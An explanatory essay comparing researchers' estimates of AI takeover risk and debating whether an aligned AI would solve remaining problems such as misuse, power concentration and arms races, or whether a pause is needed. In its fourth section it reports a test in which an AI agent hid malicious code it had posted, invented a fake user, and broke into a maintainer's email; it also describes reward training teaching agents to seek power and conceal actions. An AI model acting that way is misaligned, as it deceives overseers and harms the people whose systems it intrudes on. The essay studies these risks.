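Paul Christiano used to be one of the more hopeful people in the field. He had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He gave further estimates in November at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, quoted at length in Wells's *Driverless* (2026), and in a podcast interview, published as Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026).

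| When | Period | Condition | Risk of AI takeover or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Next year | All things considered | 4% |
| September | Next three years | All things considered | 15% |
| November | Next year | All things considered | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| November | Next year | Developers go at full speed | Significantly more than 10% |
| November | Next three years | Development continues as fast as possible | About 50% |

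The jump from 15 to 50 per cent is smaller than it looks, since the higher figure assumes that nobody slows down. Even so, Christiano's estimate probably rose. If he still put the overall risk at 15 per cent in November, he could have put the chance of full-speed development at 30 per cent at most, and only by assuming zero risk in every other case. But he told the Toronto audience that the risk stays exceptionally high even if governments slow development. The one-year figures are vaguer, and the November remark may not reflect any change, since 4 per cent is already nearer to 10 than to 1 in ratio terms.

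He argues that AI may soon be able to do all the work of AI research. AI systems would then build better systems, and within six months they might make more progress than the field has made in nearly a decade. He adds that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as possible, which can teach the agents to seek power and hide what they have done if that brings a higher score. Fast progress would make this problem harder to solve and leave less time to solve it.

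Christiano thinks recent incidents show that the second step is more than theoretical. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts the example he gave in Toronto, from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code to a public site to complete a challenge, and the software's human maintainer stood in its way. The agent hid what it had done, invented a second user to argue that its request was reasonable, and broke into the maintainer's email. At the same event, Hinton said there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one, and compared human oversight of superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult.

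These figures don't show what share of the total risk comes from misalignment, because Christiano published no comparable figures for misuse or structural harm. He came closest when he told his audience that the most likely cause of death for most of them was "an AI accident".

Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, compared the risks more explicitly in a discussion of the 2026 summit survey. Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 per cent and called takeover the main reason to expect human deaths on a massive scale in that time. This suggests that Shlegeris considers bioterrorism and AI-assisted war less likely causes of mass death. The comparison covers only deaths, so it does not show how Shlegeris would rank a dictatorship that kept most people alive.

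Nate Soares goes further than either. His book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. It argues that developers grow such systems through training without designing their aims, so the systems end up with drives nobody chose, and that nobody could correct a mistake with the first one powerful enough to take over. On this view, it hardly matters who builds superintelligence or why, because a would-be dictator would lose control of it just as a careful company would.

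Soares would therefore attribute nearly all the danger from superintelligence to misalignment, so solving misalignment would seem to remove nearly all of that danger. But he and Yudkowsky do not expect anyone to solve it in time, and they want governments to stop superintelligence from being built.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Part of the disagreement is about how much technical progress to expect. Bengio sees a path to controlling advanced AI. Christiano doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, according to Patel, and Soares is more pessimistic. They could agree completely about what an unaligned superintelligence would do and how dangerous dictators are, and still rank the two dangers differently.

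But the danger that comes after alignment can matter even more for coverage than the danger of misalignment. The table combines two values for each danger, and only the top row uses Critch's figures.

| Risk of early loss of control | Later danger for those who survive it | Total risk | Total after a perfect fix | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 77% | 85% | 77% | 10% |
| 35% | 20% | 48% | 20% | 58% |
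| 95% | 77% | 99% | 77% | 22% |
| 95% | 20% | 96% | 20% | 79% |

Someone who shared Critch's view of the later danger but thought early loss of control almost certain would still calculate a coverage of only 22 per cent. Someone who accepted Critch's 35 per cent for early loss of control but thought the later danger modest would calculate 58 per cent. Most of the debate is about how hard alignment is, but people could agree on that and still disagree about how much a solution would be worth.

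People's views also differ with how soon they expect superintelligence. If it arrives within a year or two, researchers have little time to make it safe, and slow changes in the economy have little time to hurt anyone. In the summit survey, respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, whereas those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. Estimates also depend on the period they cover. Critch expected about 28 points of early loss of control before 2030, and 40 of the 50 points of slow extinction in the decade after that, so loss of control would account for more than 70 per cent of the risk Critch expected before 2030. Critch and Christiano largely worry about the same thing over three years but seem to hold opposing views over 25, partly because Christiano's figures stop long before most of Critch's slower danger begins.

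People also count different outcomes as catastrophes. Shlegeris mostly agreed with estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people then alive, on average, and would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. Combined with a 35 per cent chance of takeover, this gives about a 9 per cent chance of extinction from that cause. The same belief would therefore be recorded as 9 per cent in a survey about extinction and 35 per cent in one about control. Bengio's scenario of a worldwide dictatorship might not appear in a survey about extinction. In the summit survey, one respondent put extinction below 10 per cent but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not even make the future bad. Another would not have called it disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on what the machines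 did.

The remaining difficulty is how to classify failures that have several causes, and Christiano's own proposal is a good example. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he thinks could take six to 12 months. In his November interview, he worried that a company might build a dangerous system and try to slow down, only for thieves to steal the system or its methods and race ahead. If the thieves then lost control of the system, most people in this debate would call the result misalignment. But it would also have required a theft and a rival with a reason to hurry, so better security or a treaty might have prevented it just as well as better alignment.

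## The argument that an aligned AI would solve the remaining problems

Most of the coverage figures so far assume that people deal with misuse and structural harm without AI help. With help from a superintelligent AI, they might do much better. If a fix for early loss of control also halved the later danger, its coverage would rise from about 10 to 55 per cent on Critch's estimates. The delegation claim, that an aligned AI would solve the remaining problems for us, is therefore the best defence of a unified solution. Someone who makes this claim can admit that alignment by itself does nothing about terrorists, dictators or arms races, and still argue that nobody needs to prepare a separate answer to them.

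### The case for delegation

Nate Soares expects misaligned AI to take over. But in 2022 he thought it practically certain that if people solved every problem involved in aiming a superintelligence at what they would ideally want, humanity would realise at least 95 per cent of the future's potential value.

Soares regards intelligence as a universal problem-solver. People can hold fewer than ten items in working memory, whereas a superintelligence might attend to millions of complex thoughts at once and find solutions that people would never reach. It might set up some guardrails and hand many choices about the future back to people. Such a system could perhaps design vaccines faster than terrorists could design pathogens, find treaty terms that frightened governments could check, and notice an economy slipping out of human control in time to act.

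*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes and criticises the view that alignment is the only problem worth working on now. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence will take over, so no other preparation will matter, while an aligned one can be used to solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse say this all-or-nothing view is common among people who expect superintelligence.

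The half about misalignment is mostly right, and it explains some of the disagreement about priorities. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 90 per cent thinks that other preparation pays off in one future out of ten. At 10 per cent, it pays off in nine out of ten. The half about aligned AI is more doubtful, because it requires five things to be true:

1. The AI arrives before anyone makes decisions that can't be reversed.
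2. It is aligned with good values, or with people who will ask it the right questions.
3. The people in control follow its advice.
4. Rival AIs and their owners don't prevent it from helping.
5. More intelligence can solve the problems that remain.

Delegation could still be very valuable if these were only partly true. In the earlier invented example, a perfect fix for accidents has a coverage of 39 per cent and leaves a 23.5 per cent risk from misuse and structural harm. If the aligned AI also removed 30 per cent each of the misuse and structural risks, coverage would rise to 57 per cent. If it removed 60 per cent of each, coverage would rise to 75 per cent, but somebody would still have to prepare for the remaining risk of about 10 per cent.

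### What "aligned" has to mean

Soares's conclusion is close to true by definition, as one reader pointed out. A machine aimed perfectly at what people ideally want, and powerful enough to get it, will produce roughly that. It is harder to say how much of the conclusion holds with a more modest kind of alignment.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines a solution to the alignment problem in the first essay of a 2025 series, *How do we solve the alignment problem?* People have solved it once they have built superintelligent agents, avoided losing control of them, and become able to use their main abilities safely. Some people then have access to the benefits of superintelligence, but they may not choose to realise them. For example, they might never use an AI to cure cancer even though it could. The problem would count as solved even if a totalitarian regime used its superintelligence mainly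 for bad purposes.

Carlsmith cares most about what he calls transition benefits, which include help with making the next generation of AI safe, improving coordination between the people and organisations involved, and dealing with other urgent existential risks. This is a version of delegation, but Carlsmith says that solving alignment in this sense is not enough on its own. By the time one developer succeeds, somebody else's rogue AI may already be loose. The successful developer may also have too little power relative to more reckless ones, or a safety method that is too slow or expensive to use in a race.

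Soares imagined something closer to what Carlsmith calls complete alignment, in which an AI fully shares the values people would endorse after unlimited reflection. Carlsmith doubts that the main benefits require anything so demanding. Complete alignment is much harder to achieve than the modest kind, but it would make the delegation argument nearly automatic. With modest alignment, whether anyone solves the remaining problems depends on who controls the AI. It would be cheating to use the modest definition to show that alignment is feasible and then switch to the complete one to show how good the future would be.

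*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (Dickens, 2025) uses "post-alignment problems" to mean the existential problems that alignment would leave behind. A reader of the essay replied that a superintelligence with adequate values would probably solve them. Dickens answered that some people use "alignment" to mean an AI that works out what is ethical and does it, while others mean an AI that does what people want, and that almost nobody is working on the ethical kind. Another reader offered Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own AI company, as an exception, because he has said he wants AI to care about all sentient beings. Dickens welcomed this but wasn't sure that Sutskever was working to bring it about.

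A second essay, *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* (2026), presents a dilemma between locking in an AI's values and making it corrigible, meaning that it obeys its controllers and lets them change its goals. If its values are locked in, its makers have to settle the difficult moral questions before they build it. If it is corrigible, they can take their time over those questions with its help, but the first person to control it could use it to take over the world, and giving everyone access would let malicious people do enormous harm.

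An AI could also obey its controllers only within fixed limits. For example, it could be trained to refuse to help with a coup. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that developers write such limits into a model's specification, the document describing how it should behave. The AI might refuse to help with an extreme concentration of power even if doing so were legal. Their example is an AI instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the President. Someone has to decide in advance how sure the AI must be that an order is unconstitutional before it refuses. Dickens accepts that some middle ground might avoid both halves of the dilemma, but thinks that anything resembling a solution is far off.

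Well-meaning controllers could still ask for the wrong things. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a superintelligent AI would be difficult to instruct sensibly, even if it wanted to follow instructions. An ant that could give orders to a person might ask for sugar and never think to ask what the surveyors at the edge of the field were planning.

### What can wait and what cannot

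MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait for superintelligence. One is nanotechnology, specifically machines that would build objects by guiding individual molecules. They expect such machines could in principle print targeted medicines, but also new kinds of bacteria that the human immune system has little defence against.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think this technology will probably come late in the burst of progress that advanced AI sets off, when superintelligent help is already available. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten experts spent the next five years preparing for it. AI systems that could do the work of 100,000 such experts would repeat those 50 person-years of work in less than five hours. Unless the danger arrived within those hours, the early work would have made almost no difference. They would still like a few people to understand the subject, because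 it could affect other problems.

An agreement to share power can't wait until superintelligence exists. The United States and China could each promise now to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it builds superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both should want this, because a guaranteed 20 per cent of the power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20 per cent chance of all of them.

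To see why the timing matters, suppose that each country has an even chance of winning and that the deal would give the winner 80 per cent and the loser 20. Suppose also that the value of a share is its square root, so the first few per cent matter much more than the last few. Having everything is then worth 1, 80 per cent is worth 0.89 and 20 per cent 0.45.

| | Value with the deal | Value without it |
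|---|---|---|
| Either country, before anyone has won | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| The winner, afterwards | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| The loser, afterwards | 0.45 | 0 |

Both countries gain by signing an agreement to share before either has won, but the winner would lose by signing one afterwards. A superintelligence that served the winner could explain this without giving it any reason to share. One with good values of its own might insist on sharing. Whether this problem can wait therefore depends on which kind of alignment developers achieve.

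The winner might also break a deal it had signed. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit it is very hard to make such promises credible, but think AI could help. They imagine countries verifiably restricting their automated armies so they have to keep to a treaty, or "treaty bots" that enforce it from outside. The best moment for a deal would therefore come when AI is good enough to enforce it and neither side yet knows who will win. That moment might be short or never come.

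Other chances to act may also close early. A group could use AI well short of superintelligence to seize a country, and would then control whatever came later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arrive before AI takeover, because helping willing and already powerful people is easier for AI than acting alone. Treaties can take years to negotiate and may then last for decades. The last significant international agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new ones by around 2027.

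Some preparation can make delegation work better by delaying a problem or getting AI help sooner. Countries could agree not to send probes to settle other star systems for now, which would give people time to consider the question with superintelligent help. Researchers could also collect the data and write the questions that would make AI useful for a particular problem a few months sooner. At the speed MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, a few months could be enough for the help to arrive before the problem.

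### Good advice and unsolved problems

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that government officials could already listen to impartial experts but often choose advisers for their loyalty, ideology or personal connections. Officials might also distrust a superintelligent adviser, or follow it only when they liked the answer. In 2025, rules made it hard for civil servants in sensitive posts in Britain and the United States to use the most powerful publicly available models.

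Intent alignment may not help here, because an AI aligned with a leader who wants flattery would try to supply it. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose setting standards early for the character of AI advisers, so that they challenge their users' views and refuse to help politicians pursue narrow self-interest. But a leader who could choose between advisers might pick a more compliant one.

Dickens illustrates the gap between knowing an answer and acting on it with factory farming, which continues even though nearly all moral philosophers consider it wrong. The companies in the earlier pollution example have the same problem. The remedy, a rule against the polluting process, is obvious without a superintelligence. An AI could draft the rule and detect cheating, but the owners would still have to accept the rule, or a government would have to impose it.

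Even if every AI system were aligned, races, power grabs and gradual disempowerment would remain, along with moral questions such as what people owe to AI systems that might be conscious. Using AI to solve these problems may come too late, because AI may not be able to solve them until it is powerful enough to create them, and by then it may already have caused them.

Intelligence should help most where the obstacle is ignorance, as with a vaccine that nobody knows how to make. It can also help resolve a conflict of interests by finding terms that everyone prefers to fighting, but only if such terms exist. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) criticises the idea of worsening known dangers such as climate change now to build a superintelligence that would fix them later. The paper questions both how close such a system is and what it could do. The second doubt would matter even if the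 system arrived next year, because a country can know how to cut its emissions and decide not to.

Philosophy may be the hardest case. Developers train AI by rewarding good work, but Dickens doubts that anyone can judge philosophy at the highest level well enough to do this. Experts can tell that Kant was a better philosopher than an undergraduate, but perhaps not whether he was better than Hume. One reader of Dickens replied that a superintelligence would almost by definition be better at philosophy than people. Wei Dai, who has written about AI and philosophy, objected in a comment on the 2026 essay that an AI could be superhuman in other areas and still be incompetent at philosophy.

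The argument holds if the aligned AI is superintelligent in Carlsmith's sense, meaning far better than any expert at essentially every intellectual task. But developers might build an AI that is superhuman at weapons design and AI research long before they build one that meets this definition. Dickens expects AI to become good at AI research before philosophy, so AI progress could become uncontrollable before AI could provide the philosophical help people were counting on.

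### Pausing instead

The 2025 essay lists eight post-alignment problems, including misuse, gradual disempowerment, the welfare of AI systems and moral error. Dickens thinks conventional research will not solve them if transformative AI arrives within a decade, because philosophers have made little progress on some similar problems in 300 years. Getting even one of them wrong could be catastrophic. If researchers had an independent 90 per cent chance of solving each problem, they would have only a 43 per cent chance of solving all eight.

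This calculation also shows why delegation is attractive. A superintelligence that could solve one of these problems could probably solve several others, so its successes would tend to be correlated. Most human research projects deal with only one problem at a time. Dickens argues that a global pause would help with all the problems at once, including alignment, by giving people more time to work on them. Dickens adds that AI companies are at least trying to solve alignment, but mostly ignore the other problems.

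Dickens is unsure whether a pause is achievable or would help. People mostly don't care about the suffering of wild animals or of AI systems, so they might use the extra time badly, and an aligned superintelligence might do better than they would. Dickens also accepts that working on particular problems might be more cost-effective. A reader researching economic inequality and the concentration of power supported a global pause but had no idea how to help bring one about, whereas they could see some ways to work on their own problem. Another reader was more hopeful after lobbying politicians in Arizona. One politician already supported a ban on superintelligence, one had introduced an AI safety bill, and one had become visibly concerned. These responses are encouraging, but a global pause would also need rival governments to agree.

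Dickens complains that researchers working on post-alignment problems rarely consider slowing AI down. MacAskill and Moorhouse do, suggesting that a leading country could build a large enough lead to slow down safely, or that countries could agree on mandatory testing before release. They also suggest starting the period of fastest progress sooner to make it less abrupt, which is nearly the opposite of a pause.

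The timing of a pause may matter as much as the decision to have one. One reader of the 2026 essay wanted to slow down once AI could greatly speed up work on these problems. Dickens had considered a similar plan, in which developers build roughly human-level AI, stop there, and use it to prepare for superintelligence. Dickens objected that this wouldn't reduce the risk of misalignment or misuse, because the human-level AI would already have to be aligned and secure. Another reader replied that it would reduce misalignment risk compared with going straight to superintelligence, because people would have much better evidence that they could control a human-level system.

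That reply seems right, and the plan keeps much of the benefit of delegation, since people would get expert help before they had to hand anything over to a system they couldn't correct. Carlsmith also calls AI short of full superintelligence a key source of hope. But the plan depends on stopping when the next step would be most profitable, so people would have to prepare in advance both an agreement to stop and the means of enforcing it.

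### One dominant AI or many

The most ambitious reply to *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* is that competition between superintelligences would not last. An AI that had to keep consulting its owner would lose to one that didn't, so owners would replace obedient AIs with independent ones that shared their values. The strongest AI might then take over. If several were evenly matched, they could negotiate a single set of goals and act as one. Everything would then go as well as it could by the standards of the people behind the resulting AI, and the only remaining problem would be to make sure the right people were involved when it was first switched on.

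Dickens found these steps reasonable and conceded that a good person with absolute power would solve every post-alignment problem at once. But Dickens saw almost no chance of good people winning a struggle for that power, because power-hungry people are better at such struggles. The reply agreed that the struggle might be hard enough to require a pause.

Whether or not the AIs would merge, the premises of the delegation argument look quite different in the two worlds.

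| Premise | One dominant AI | Many competing AIs |
|---|---|---|
| It arrives in time | Only if nobody seizes power with a weaker AI first | Only if the race leaves time to use its help |
| It has good values or good questioners | Everything depends on one set of values | Good owners may restrain bad ones |
| Controllers follow its advice | One group has to | Every owner who could cause a catastrophe has to |
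| Rivals don't prevent it | True by definition | True only if rivals can make binding agreements |
| Intelligence can solve the rest | Arms races end, but moral questions remain | Solutions also need agreement |

The argument is strongest if there is one dominant AI with good values of its own. Such an AI would have no rivals and could stop an arms race or a polluting industry without needing anyone to take its advice. This is close to what Soares imagined. But if the dominant AI only obeys its owner, the lack of rivals means that nobody can correct the owner.

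Competition between AIs protects against malicious owners who need a majority to do harm, but not against those who can do it alone. Suppose each owner of a superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of being malicious. With one dominant AI, that is also the chance that a malicious owner is in charge. With ten equally powerful AIs and independent owners, the chance that malicious owners form a majority is about 0.6 per cent, so a dictatorship that needed a majority would be very unlikely. But the chance that at least one of the ten is malicious is 89 per cent. If a single owner could release a pathogen that killed nearly everyone, the other nine would need AIs that could detect it and protect people before it spread.
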